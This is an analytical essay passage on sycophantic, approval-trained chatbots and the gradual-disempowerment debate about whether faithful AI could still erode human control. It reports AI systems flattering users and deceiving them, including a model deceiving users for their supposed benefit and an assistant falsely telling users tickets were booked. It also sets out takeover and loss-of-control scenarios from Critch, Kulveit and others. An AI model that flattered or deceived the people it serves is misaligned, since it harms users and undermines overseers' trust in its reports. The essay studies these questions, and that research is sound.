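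The technical difficulty is credit assignment. If someone is unhappy with a relationship after three months and 400 messages, it is unclear which messages to reward less. Anderson and colleagues described a user who keeps asking why a romantic interest hasn't replied. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer each time, but weeks of it can stop the user from facing the truth. The researchers suggested three kinds of training signal, each needing more resources than the last. The first would score each answer for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty. The second would train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third would compare whole conversations after their results are known.

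They responded to the charge of paternalism by making the mode optional, though they accepted that labels and defaults can still steer people. But the users who most enjoy constant agreement may be the least likely to choose a chatbot that challenges them. Developers also have reasons not to promote it, because retention targets and usage-based pricing reward longer conversations even when shorter ones would help more.

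### How far ahead a user must look

Users can also try to teach a system what they really want by ignoring what tempts them. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculated how much foresight this takes. In his model, a user decides deliberately whether to engage with an item, but impulse determines for how long. The algorithm tries to maximise the time she spends and learns about her from what she accepts and refuses.

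Suppose she wants calm music while she works, but the service offers songs by a favourite singer, which distract her and hold her attention twice as long. Calm music is worth 10 to her at each step and the singer is worth 8. She values each step at γ times the one before, where γ is less than 1. If she always accepts the singer, the total value is 8/(1 − γ). If she refuses at the first step, she gets nothing then, but the algorithm learns what kind of listener she is and plays calm music from then on, which is worth 10γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better if

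10γ > 8, which means γ > 0.8

Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which has to be longer than

10 / (10 − 8) = 5 steps

A user who looks less far ahead keeps accepting the singer, and her losses grow as long as she uses the service. If the singer were worth 9, she would need to look more than 10 steps ahead to refuse. She needs more patience to refuse a temptation that is closer to what she really wants, because each refusal sacrifices nearly as much as before and gains her less.

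Shirali found that a small button for showing disinterest would help, even if pressing it were a nuisance. If pressing it lowered the user's utility by 1, the required horizon in this example would fall from 5 steps to 3.5, because she could signal her interests without giving up the singer entirely.

The threshold applies when so many people really do prefer the singer that their taste determines what the service plays by default. If more listeners shared Anna's taste, she could steer the service more easily. The model also assumes that she knows what is good for her. Patience therefore solves her problem in this model, but it doesn't solve that of Bruno, the café owner, who has no reason to press any button because he doesn't realise that the chatbot is flattering him.

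### Faithful to the rating or misaligned with the rater

An approval-trained system is arguably faithful to people because it gives them what they choose. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold, and Altman restored the old one for paying subscribers. One user told him that the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o showed how successful it was. Users protested again when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, although only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still used it every day (Fortune, 2026). These people had tried the alternative and still wanted GPT-4o. If "want" refers to present wishes, GPT-4o was doing what they wanted by being warm and agreeable, even if it had helped to form that wish.

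The shoppers in the study by Liang and colleagues wanted a product with a particular feature, and the chatbot misled them even though it had the list of features. The booking assistant had likewise received the error message before it told users that their tickets were booked. Christiano's apple-buying assistant makes an honest mistake, but these two systems had the information they needed and still did not do what their users wanted, even in the narrowest sense.

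Such a chatbot might mean well and have mistaken approval for benefit. To look for evidence, Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, but it also misread facts to fit the advice that training had rewarded, and it was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this doesn't settle what the model was trying to do. Still, thinking through the facts almost never improved the model's advice, as it should have if the model was well-meaning but mistaken.

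A rating is only a proxy for what someone wants, so it can't be a principal. A system that is faithful to the rating is faithful to the rater only when the rater wants exactly what the rating rewards. That may often have been true of GPT-4o's devoted users, and in those cases any harm comes from their preferences. The shoppers and travellers did not want exactly what the ratings rewarded, so the systems were misaligned with them, although the misalignment arose because there were things they could not check.

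The swap test gives different results for the two groups. A faithful replacement would tell the shoppers which televisions lack 8K resolution, and the harm would stop. It would still agree with users who want agreement and don't want to hear doubts. For the shoppers, the test correctly identifies the system's present aim as the cause, but it doesn't show where that aim came from. If developers kept training the replacements on immediate ratings, the old behaviour would probably return within the next few updates.

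Changing when people rate can also remove the harm. Liang and colleagues raised the average purchase score by 0.59 just by moving the rating to after the outcome. A faithful system would also have prevented the loss, so someone measuring each remedy separately might credit both with preventing nearly all of it. Here the short-sighted rating produces the misaligned system, so fixing either one is enough. Dora's three causes worked separately, so removing one achieved nothing.

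The result also depends on whether the principal is the user or the developer. In April 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy and the company withdrew the update within days, so a system faithful to OpenAI would not have flattered people as that one did. In October, OpenAI set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. In December, the Journal reported, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". By then the company knew those signals could encourage flattery, though it believed it had dealt with the worst effects and said it had limited the signals' weight in training. If a developer knowingly accepts some flattery in return for more daily users, a system faithful to that developer will flatter users, and the swap will not prevent it.

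## The argument that faithful AI would still produce the drift

Some researchers think that faithful AI systems could harm whole societies as well as individual users. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI system tried to seize power and each one did its job as specified. It concludes that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this.

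In outline, the argument is:

1. AI systems will mostly serve firms and states.
2. Firms and states serve people largely because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
3. AI will end most of this dependence.
4. People's other means of control, such as votes, ownership and consumer choice, will not make up for the loss.
5. So firms and states will serve people less and less, and AI systems that serve these bodies faithfully will help them do it.

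Kulveit and colleagues supported the fourth premise by pointing out that many of these other means also work only while people are needed. A strike is useless against an employer who can hire competent AI workers instead, and a boycott does little if the customers have hardly any money.

The argument has no premise about impatience. A firm that plans for the next hundred years could stop needing people just as easily as one that plans for the next quarter. If the argument is sound, some of the drift would come neither from misaligned AI nor from short-sighted people.

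Faithful AI would still produce drift in the sense used here, because it would turn tolerable proxies into bad ones. Profit and tax revenue are rough guides to people's welfare today, partly because firms have to attract workers and customers and governments need productive taxpayers. If AI supplies the work and the revenue, both figures can rise while most people benefit little.

### The economy, culture and the state

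Labour has received about 60 per cent of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of that output. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee as an example. The farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it mostly work for their own benefit, and customers can pay for it because they also do useful work. If AI replaces human labour, then by default money stops flowing to workers. People may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which would speed up the change.

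The result could be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich or even get richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Their account of culture draws on evolutionary theory. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out with the communities that held them. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas could remove this limit. An early, fairly harmless example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Even models from other companies could take on the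 same character after a few lines of prompting.

Rulers who needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of their citizens' taxes, can more easily ignore the public and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a government living on taxes from AI companies would come to resemble them. It might also replace with AI the officials and soldiers who can now refuse orders.

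The state could try to fix the economy, for instance by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the remedy works only as long as the state keeps acting in the public's interest.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, described a more concrete version of the problem in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that many powerful AI systems exist and no single one dominates.

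In his story, companies buy software that helps managers and soon replaces most of them. Firms that automate less fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. For a while, people enjoy plenty of very cheap goods. This makes it hard to take the companies to court, because competition law is based on harm to consumers. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies and cannot shut them down. The machines don't need farmland, drinking water or oxygen, so these then gradually run out.

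Critch retold the story with some roles changed. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks keep up with the automated companies and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Every version ends the same way. Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. He compared it to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there no matter who leads and even if someone wanders off for a while. Aligning one AI system or one company might therefore not change where the world is heading.

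The walkers, however, want to eat at the restaurant, whereas nobody in the production web wants the oxygen to run out. In the comments, Paul Christiano asked why companies would pursue production for its own sake if their AI systems were aligned with their shareholders. He agreed that an aligned company would automate fully, trade with the others and produce as efficiently as it could. But it would use the proceeds as its shareholders wished, and they would presumably want to stay alive. Another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, also thought the story described ordinary misalignment between AI systems and their owners.

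In the original text, Critch wrote that the companies' true objectives were "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from training on productive business practices, so replacing these systems with faithful ones would remove the aims that lead to disaster in the story. When Christiano pressed the point, Critch said he would have called the firms "imperfectly aligned" but was happy to accept "misaligned".

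### The automated chief executive

Critch then described how things might go wrong even with a highly aligned system. A company's board appoints an automated chief executive and meets it regularly to correct its decisions. The board realises these meetings slow the company down, so it orders fewer of them. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Other boards do the same, and each wishes the rest would stop.

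Suppose two such companies are each worth 10 to their boards if both keep the check-ins. If only one board drops them, its company takes customers from the other and is worth 12, while the other falls to 4. If both drop them, each company is worth 7, because the chief executives make more choices that the boards dislike. Each board does better by dropping the check-ins whatever the other does, since 12 is more than 10 and 7 is more than 4. Both therefore end up with 7 when they could have had 10. Patient boards with obedient systems can thus reach a result that neither wanted, though the example doesn't show how often real competition is this harsh.

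Critch called the chief executive "highly aligned" because it followed the board's instructions and kept the board satisfied, given the competition. He blamed the harm on the boards' failure to reach a bargain with one another. Christiano disagreed, writing that keeping someone "locally happy" while drifting further from what they really want is "a paradigm example of being misaligned". If someone takes your belongings and returns them only when you check every day, you have to spend time checking because of their bad intentions.

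Critch and Christiano also used the word "aligned" differently. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and thought it dangerous to treat almost complete alignment as complete. If each decision preserved 99.99 per cent of what the board cared about and the losses compounded, only about 37 per cent would remain after 10,000 decisions, and practically nothing after a million. Christiano was willing to talk about degrees, but he did not think this chief executive was a borderline case.

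Critch's arithmetic assumes that no later decision repairs an earlier one. A chief executive trying to do what the board wanted would look for and correct its own mistakes, so small errors need not add up to a disaster. One trying only to keep the board content would have no reason to correct a mistake the board hadn't noticed.

Whether the chief executive was misaligned depends on what the check-ins were for. If they only told it what the board wanted, then without them it would make more honest mistakes, like the assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. It would still be aligned by Christiano's definition, and the harm would come from the board's decision to save time. But if the check-ins were the only thing that stopped the chief executive from pursuing some other goal, it was misaligned from the start. Critch's description leaves both possibilities open. One commenter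 suggested judging the degree of misalignment by how much work a check-in took. If a small team could do one within a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned, but if it took a large part of the effort that had gone into training the system, the misalignment was serious.

The boards could still end up with 7 instead of 10 with a faithful chief executive, so a mild version of the story holds up under the swap test. The deadly version is much harder to defend. A system that knows its decisions will leave the board without food or air is not making an honest mistake, and Christiano counted such a system as misaligned even if it behaved well whenever the board could check. The board could also knowingly gamble with everyone's lives, but the story would then depend on people being exceptionally reckless.

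Critch put the chance at 10 per cent or more that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and at most about 3 per cent that a single system would take over the world. Carl Shulman replied that scenarios of gradual loss of control were very hard to construct without an extreme failure to align AI systems with the companies and governments they serve, partly because aligned systems would warn those institutions' leaders.

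### Davidson's objections

Tom Davidson, who had studied agency theory with Carlier, made a similar case against Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He thought the most convincing versions of their scenario either relied on misalignment or ended with a few people holding most of the power. He thought all humans could lose power even if alignment were solved, but guessed this was ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

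Davidson's economic objection is that income has to go to someone. If people stop earning wages and AI systems don't earn any, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from new copies may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. Davidson also saw no reason competition would lead AI systems to own property, since an owner can let an AI system make money without supervision and still keep the money.

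*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) offers some support for this argument. In its model, once human thinking is no longer essential, physical capital such as machines and buildings becomes the main limit on growth, so people who own it own something scarce. If AI systems also accumulate capital, a human economy and an AI economy may exist side by side, provided the AI systems respect human property rights.

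David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, doubted that owning assets would be enough. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he compared today's owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had political connections but largely missed out on the new wealth. One weakness of the comparison is that the owners Davidson describes could have highly capable AI systems investing for them, whereas the aristocrats had to rely on human stewards.

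Davidson's objection is also weak when applied to people who own almost nothing. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to capital. The poorer nine-tenths of households earn 45 of the wages and own a tenth of the capital, so they receive 49 in total. AI then replaces all human labour and raises output to 1,000, all of which goes to capital. If ownership hasn't changed, these households now receive 100, about double their previous income, but their share of total income has fallen from 49 per cent to 10 per cent. Their influence over what the economy produces may fall just as far, unless the state intervenes.

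Davidson conceded that economic power would become much more concentrated. His point was that some humans would still have it.

On culture, he argued that AI systems may produce most of what people watch and read, but people with money will decide what sells. He said those who fall for harmful content will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are flourishing. Kulveit answered that this takes people's preferences as given, when culture largely forms them. He gave the example of anonymous accounts that influence right-wing debate in the United States, although the people in India and Pakistan who run them have almost no economic power.

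Davidson replied that humans would still control culture because they would own the AI systems that make it. But the owners may only want people's attention, as social media companies do, in which case their control would not protect the audience.

Davidson agreed that governments would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they didn't need. But he could not see how the few dozen people at the top of the leading states and AI companies would lose power too, since they would have strong selfish reasons to prevent it and would be few enough to reach an agreement.

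He also rejected the assumption that handing decisions over to AI is bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might serve them better than they serve themselves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related point that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

### Kulveit's reply about institutions

Kulveit replied that much depends on what "aligned" means. If it means a system does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't terrible, he thought convincing versions of the scenario needed neither misalignment nor a small group in control. If it means carrying out what all of humanity would want after ideal reflection, he agreed that those versions depended on misalignment. Davidson said this clarified their disagreement, because even alignment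 in the weaker sense made him much less worried about gradual disempowerment.

Kulveit also disputed Davidson's picture of a few dozen people in charge. In his experience, chief executives and prime ministers often serve the logic of their institutions more than they direct those institutions, and receive power, status and money in return. People can also keep formal authority after losing real control. Britain's tax authority descends from bodies that collected customs for medieval kings, who had a real say in how the money was raised and spent. It still works in the name of His Majesty, but the King no longer has that say.

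Kulveit expected institutions to align their AI systems with the institution rather than with its leader. A US government system faithful to the president personally, for example, would bring the country close to dictatorship, so both the state and its citizens would fight it. If the system were instead faithful to the state in general, officials might gradually be left to rubber-stamp its decisions. This is his best argument, because it shows how a sensible precaution against tyranny could produce a government that no human really directs.

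One commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs had good reason to give way politely. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual loss of influence. Davidson asked why leaders would not notice what was happening and change the AI systems' goals, and why a system aligned with the state would not pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people.

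Davidson's last question exposes a gap in the argument. An institution has no mind, so someone has to decide what being faithful to it means. A health ministry, for example, has a founding law that requires it to keep people healthy, and it has targets for waiting lists and spending. An AI system that followed the targets would produce drift even if nobody at the ministry was short-sighted, while one that followed the law would reduce it. Kulveit's conclusion depends on AI systems mostly following the targets. That is plausible for firms, which already judge most of their decisions by profit, but less certain for democratic governments, where courts and voters can insist that agencies follow their founding laws.

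### Versions that depend on short-sighted people

Davidson tried to make the strongest case that disempowerment could happen even if alignment were solved, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, companies know how to make truthful AI but sell flattering AI because customers prefer it in the short term. Governments want systems that justify their own plans. Companies start to believe their own marketing, so even their staff stop using truthful systems. A minority who want the truth can still get it for a time, but everyone else takes their warnings as insults and outvotes them. Davidson still thought this unlikely, partly because employees would have good reasons to want truthful systems for themselves.

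One of Kulveit's co-authors added that a leader might knowingly accept a bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power followed by an AI takeover. If some leaders did this, others might have to follow to keep up. An AI system that carried out the bargain would be faithful, and the takeover would result from the leader's indifference to what came afterwards.

In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Subramanyam Sahoo (2026) describes a scenario set around 2049 in which governments keep focusing on emergency relief for visibly collapsing industries while people more slowly lose economic influence. This short-sightedness resembles that of the voters who reward disaster relief but not preparation. The scenario is not evidence that governments will behave this way, but it shows how short-termism could make the loss of dependence harder to correct.

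### Which premises hold up

The first premise, that AI systems will mostly serve firms and states, is reasonable for the systems that will matter most, such as those that run companies or government departments. It is less true of consumer products. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), a report on gradual disempowerment, begins with the many new personal assistants from Meta, Google and OpenAI. These assistants could help users defend their own interests, although Kulveit doubted that any developer was seriously trying to align its systems with individual people.

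The claim that institutions serve people because they need them is partly right. Rentier states are good evidence for it, but Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. Pensioners are another exception. Most no longer work, but governments court them because they vote and because younger people expect to be pensioners one day. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a forum post from 2026, questions whether institutions are as well aligned with people today as Kulveit and colleagues assumed. If they are less aligned, people have less to lose but also less power to put things right.

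To end this dependence, AI would have to be able to do nearly everything people do, including physical work. That looks more likely than it did when Critch wrote. But important work could drift from what people care about before then, while people are still doing some of it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes how teams of people and AI systems might outcompete people working alone, even if what the teams produce reflects human values less well.

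The fourth premise, that nothing else will make up for the loss, is the weakest. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticised Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, but Jedlička expects people who see the danger to organise and resist, perhaps violently. The criticism is fair, though Kulveit and colleagues did propose responses, and resistance can fail or be badly aimed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also treats the outcome as avoidable. In its model, firms deploy AI systems without checking them properly because they keep the profits while others bear the risk of disaster. This leads to a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity grows explosively but humans have little control, unless shared systems for checking AI and strict liability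 rules change firms' incentives.

The argument therefore gives good reason to expect that faithful AI could leave most people with much less influence, particularly those who own little and live under governments that can safely ignore them. It gives much weaker reason to think that no human would remain in charge. Davidson treats rule by a small elite as a different danger from gradual disempowerment. But in either case, a citizen with no shares and no effective vote would face institutions that have stopped pursuing what most people care about, and replacing those institutions' AI systems with faithful ones would not change that.

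## Whether competition favours short-sighted principals

Giving everyone a faithful AI system could change who ends up with money and power, even though it would not change what anyone wants. If people who neglect the future keep gaining money and power, the drift will get worse even if most people start out patient. Some of it may correct itself if patient people gain them instead.

Competition can favour short-termism in two ways. It can replace patient principals with impatient ones, as when a company that skimps on maintenance undercuts a careful rival and puts it out of business. It can also force patient principals to act impatiently to survive.

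### The two-team model

David Duvenaud argued in his interview with Wiblin that competition would cause a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned. A defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* offered a simple model of such a race in the online discussion of the paper. Two teams of people and AI systems compete, with people in charge of both at the start, and the team with more power at the end of the week survives. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by then. Team B asks for the same, but only if its people are sure to stay in charge. The defender predicted that team A would survive but that its people would no longer be in charge.

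Team B's AI has to wait for people to decide, which can only reduce its options. Team A's AI can do anything team B's can, and it can also act without waiting. The defender thought that once AI could simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that gave people hours or weeks to think would be destroying itself.

The race in this model is as harsh as possible: the loser gets nothing, so if the teams start level, even a tiny disadvantage leaves team B with nothing. A critic in the same discussion suggested a more realistic version, in which team B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and its people ask their AI to make them, and not just the team, as powerful as possible. If alignment is solved, that AI can pursue power exactly as team A's does and let team B's people decide later how to use it. Team B then wins almost half the time.

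If alignment is not solved, team B has to stop and work on it. Suppose this takes a month and succeeds half the time. Team B then wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6, and it can trust its AI in only half of those cases, so its chance of success falls from 1/2 to 1/6. The critic blamed this loss on misalignment and thought team B would have to do the alignment work only once.

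The defender expected careful teams to remain at a disadvantage, because showing that a system is faithful would still take substantial resources even if the system was faithful. Teams that skipped the checks would win. An intent-aligned system might offer to build a successor that would win the race but had only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, and its principal might accept. A principal who accepted ten such offers in a row would have about a 35 per cent chance of still having an aligned system.

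Faithful AI therefore removes most of team B's disadvantage only if team B knows its AI is faithful. Otherwise team B is in the same position as Bruno, who could not tell which vendor to trust.

Another participant illustrated what it costs to keep people involved with two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One pays a person $5,000 and spends the rest on five automated workers, while the other has ten automated workers and no people. Investors would prefer the second company. But people can stay in charge without taking up half the budget. A company that spends $1 million a month could have 1,000 automated workers, or 995 and a human director. The director's salary hardly matters at that size, though the time the director takes to make decisions still might.

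### Managers who gain nothing by honesty

Stock markets usually impose milder penalties on managers than those in the two-team model. But *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that stock markets can make managers short-sighted even when no investor is fooled.

In Stein's model, a company's earnings have a lasting part and a temporary part, and nobody can observe the two separately. Investors therefore use this year's earnings to forecast later ones. The manager can secretly raise this year's earnings by reducing next year's, for example by spending less on looking after customers. Each extra dollar this year reduces next year's earnings by more than the previous one did, because the manager sacrifices the least valuable projects first.

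Suppose investors know that companies typically inflate their earnings by $2 million, so they subtract $2 million from whatever a company reports. If a company earned $10 million and reports $12 million, investors value it correctly. If its manager reports $10 million, they assume it earned $8 million. The manager therefore inflates the figure, even though this deceives no one. Stein compared this to the prisoner's dilemma. Managers and investors would do better if managers were honest and investors believed them, but then each manager could gain by cheating.

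Let r be the yearly return that investors require, π the fraction of their own shares that managers expect to sell at today's price, and α the weight that investors give to this year's earnings in their forecasts. The manager keeps inflating until one more dollar this year would cost the company next year

[(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα/r] dollars

A manager who plans to sell no shares has a π of 0 and stops at 1 + r, which is best for the company. If r is 10 per cent, α is 0.2 and the manager expects to sell one share in twenty, the expression comes to about 1.27. The manager then turns down hidden long-term projects that return less than 27 per cent, although investors would accept 10 per cent. In another version, π is the chance of a takeover that would force the manager to sell every share at the market price.

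This manager will probably keep most of the shares and has good reason to care about the future. Yet the company behaves as if an impatient manager had replaced a patient one, although that has not happened.

The model applies only to spending that investors can't see. They can easily see a new factory, but they struggle to tell money spent on winning loyal customers from ordinary running costs. The pressure is also weaker at a start-up with no product yet, because its current earnings reveal little about its future. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that even shareholders who will sell very soon gain from a long-term investment if the share price reflects its value at once. Impatient owners therefore make a company short-sighted only if they also can't see or judge what it is investing in.

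AI systems that faithfully served their managers would inflate earnings when asked. An honest manager could not convince investors by having the system vouch for the accounts, because a dishonest manager's system would vouch for false ones. Investors' systems might help by detecting neglected customers or overworked staff, but managers' systems would look for cuts that are harder to detect.

### Why patient people accumulate wealth

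In other economic models, patient people do better. In Becker's *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980), the most patient household ends up owning all the capital.

Suppose there are two kinds of household, the Patels and the Quinns. The Patels give next year 96 per cent of the weight they give this year, and the Quinns give it 92 per cent. A household adds to its savings if its weight on next year, multiplied by 1 plus the return on capital, is more than 1. The Patels therefore add to their savings when the return is above 4.2 per cent, and the Quinns when it is above 8.7 per cent.

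While capital is scarce, it might return 10 per cent, and both the Patels and the Quinns save. But each additional machine adds less to output than the one before, so the return falls as capital accumulates. At 7 per cent, the Patels still save, but the Quinns have begun to spend what they own. By the time the return settles at 4.2 per cent, the Quinns have sold all their capital and live on their wages.

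Hayashi describes a harsher split if the return on capital never falls, with some households growing richer without limit while the others decline to nothing or to bare subsistence. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin found an exception to the rule that only the most patient households own capital. If new households keep arriving with no wealth, less patient households can sometimes keep some capital too.

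Impatience would do much more financial harm if AI replaced human labour. The Quinns can run down their savings because they still have wages. Without wages or state support, they would have nothing to live on once their savings were gone.

In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied which traders survive in financial markets, meaning that their share of total consumption does not shrink to nothing. They first assumed complete markets, in which people can insure against or bet on every possible event. Under that assumption, a trader's survival depends only on patience and accurate beliefs, not on how much they dislike risk.

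When the same kind of event keeps recurring independently, like tosses of a coin, the survivors are the traders with the highest value of

ln β − I

where β is the weight they give next year compared with this year, and I measures how far their beliefs are from the true probabilities. Suppose a fair coin decides each year's harvest. One trader has a β of 0.98 but believes that heads comes up 60 per cent of the time, which makes I about 0.020. Their total is −0.041. Another has a β of 0.97 and knows the coin is fair, so their total is −0.030. The second trader survives although the first is more patient.

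If faithful AI gave every trader equally accurate forecasts, and they all believed them, patience alone would decide who survived. In these markets, spreading good AI widely would help patient people by removing the advantage that impatient people can get from knowing more.

The advantage of patience grows slowly, however. With complete markets, accurate beliefs and a common assumption about tastes, the Quinns' consumption would take about 16 years to halve relative to the Patels'. Many companies could fail and many officials could lose office in that time. Blume and Easley also found that their conclusions can fail to hold when markets are incomplete. Real markets are incomplete. For example, a mayor can't buy insurance against losing an election for having repaired the sewers.

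A firm can also last long without serving its owners well. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), a survey of this research, Blume and Easley describe Dutta and Radner's result that firms that serve their owners best, by maximising the expected discounted value of dividends, will almost certainly fail eventually. These firms pay out spare cash instead of hoarding it, so a long enough run of losses ruins them. Firms that hold back more money have some chance of lasting forever. If new firms follow varied enough strategies, almost all survivors will eventually be firms that did not maximise profits.

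Critch worried about a similar outcome. He argued that organisations that use their resources only to acquire more tend to beat those that want to spend them on something worthwhile, such as people's relationships with their children. On this view, people could lose influence to more patient rivals.

### How much spending costs

Christiano replied to Critch that organisations of this kind would win very slowly. He estimated that if the average person saved 99 per cent of their income and he saved 95 per cent, his share of the world's wealth would roughly halve by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

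The loss would be smaller than that if wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate. When the economy has grown by a factor G, a person who saves a fraction s while the average is 0.99 has their original share multiplied by

G^(s/0.99 − 1)

If G is 10,000 and s is 0.95, this is about 0.69, so Christiano would lose less than a third of his share. To lose half, he would have to save only about 92 per cent, or the economy would have to grow by a factor of about 28 million. His estimate would be right if people saved a fraction of all their wealth, not just their income, and the economy grew by about 73 per cent between one decision and the next.

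The correction strengthens his argument, but the result depends heavily on how much a person spends:

| Fraction of income saved | Fraction of original share left | Growth in the person's own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.69 | 6,900-fold |
| 90% | 0.43 | 4,300-fold |
| 80% | 0.17 | 1,700-fold |
| 50% | 0.01 | 105-fold |

A person who spends half their income becomes about a hundred times richer but loses nearly all their influence relative to others. Christiano thought people would need to spend far less than that, because staying safe and keeping today's quality of life would take only a small part of a much larger economy. A critic in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* made a similar point, estimating that feeding everyone takes about 1 per cent of the world's current output. Living as comfortably as today takes far more than food, as someone replied, but today's entire output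 would be only 0.01 per cent of an economy 10,000 times as large.

Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run. He was more worried about the early years of powerful AI, because he thought fairly short-sighted organisations that cared only about power could quickly overtake the rest during that period. Christiano asked what would give them such a large advantage. A difference in saving rates alone would not, because there would have been little growth by then to amplify it.

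### When a principal can afford to wait

The models give different results mainly because they rest on different assumptions about failure. The Patels can have a bad year and carry on saving, whereas team B can't recover from a bad week. Patience is an advantage when people can keep what they own and survive bad years, but not when one poor quarter, lost election or lost race removes them.

Suppose patient companies grow by 8 per cent a year and impatient ones by 5 per cent. Each year, 5 per cent of the patient companies and 1 per cent of the impatient ones go under and lose everything. The total wealth of each group then grows by a yearly factor of

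1.08 × 0.95 = 1.026 for the patient companies, and 1.05 × 0.99 = 1.040 for the impatient ones

Impatient companies gradually take over, although each patient company grows faster while it survives. Patient companies would take over instead if their failure rate were below about 3.75 per cent.

If the groups start with equal numbers of equally rich companies, about 8 per cent of the patient ones and 61 per cent of the impatient ones survive for 50 years. But each surviving patient company is about four times as rich as a surviving impatient one. Anyone who studied only the richest companies would conclude that patient companies do better, because they would miss the many patient companies that had failed.

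Managers can lower their risk of removal by keeping cash in reserve or fighting off takeovers. Stein cited Abegglen and Stalk (1985), who reported that US executives ranked a higher share price second among nine company goals, while Japanese executives ranked it last. They attributed this partly to Japanese companies' protection from hostile takeovers, which they thought gave successful companies a competitive advantage. Japan's long stagnation after 1990 makes that advantage look less certain. Protection can also shelter bad managers, which is why some economists want takeovers to be easy.

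Faithful AI could help patient companies by cutting the cost of surviving a bad year. It could also let a rival copy a product and take its market within weeks, which would leave less time for long-term investments to pay off. If both happen, patient companies gain only when the lower costs help them more than the faster copying hurts them.

Secure property matters just as much. Christiano thought that wars typically transfer wealth far faster than savers would overtake spenders, and that taxes usually move much more wealth from high savers to low savers than the difference in saving creates. Faithful AI would serve a thief or an invading army as readily as it would serve the owner. If it made attack easier than defence, the biggest savers would be the most attractive targets.

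Carl Shulman argued that a handful of governments are powerful enough to make large sacrifices for safety and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Their position is like that of a team that starts several months ahead in the two-team model. Shulman conceded that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them.

### Prevention and crises in government

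Unlike the Patels, officials don't own the gains from their patience. Voters tend to reward disaster relief more than preparation, so officials who prepare can lose office before the benefits appear.

Suppose neglecting preparation gives an official a 60 per cent chance of winning each election, while funding it lowers the chance to 50 per cent. After three elections, about 22 per cent of the officials who neglected it and 12.5 per cent of those who funded it are still in office. Unlike patient companies, the patient officials who survive have not gained power to make up for their smaller numbers.

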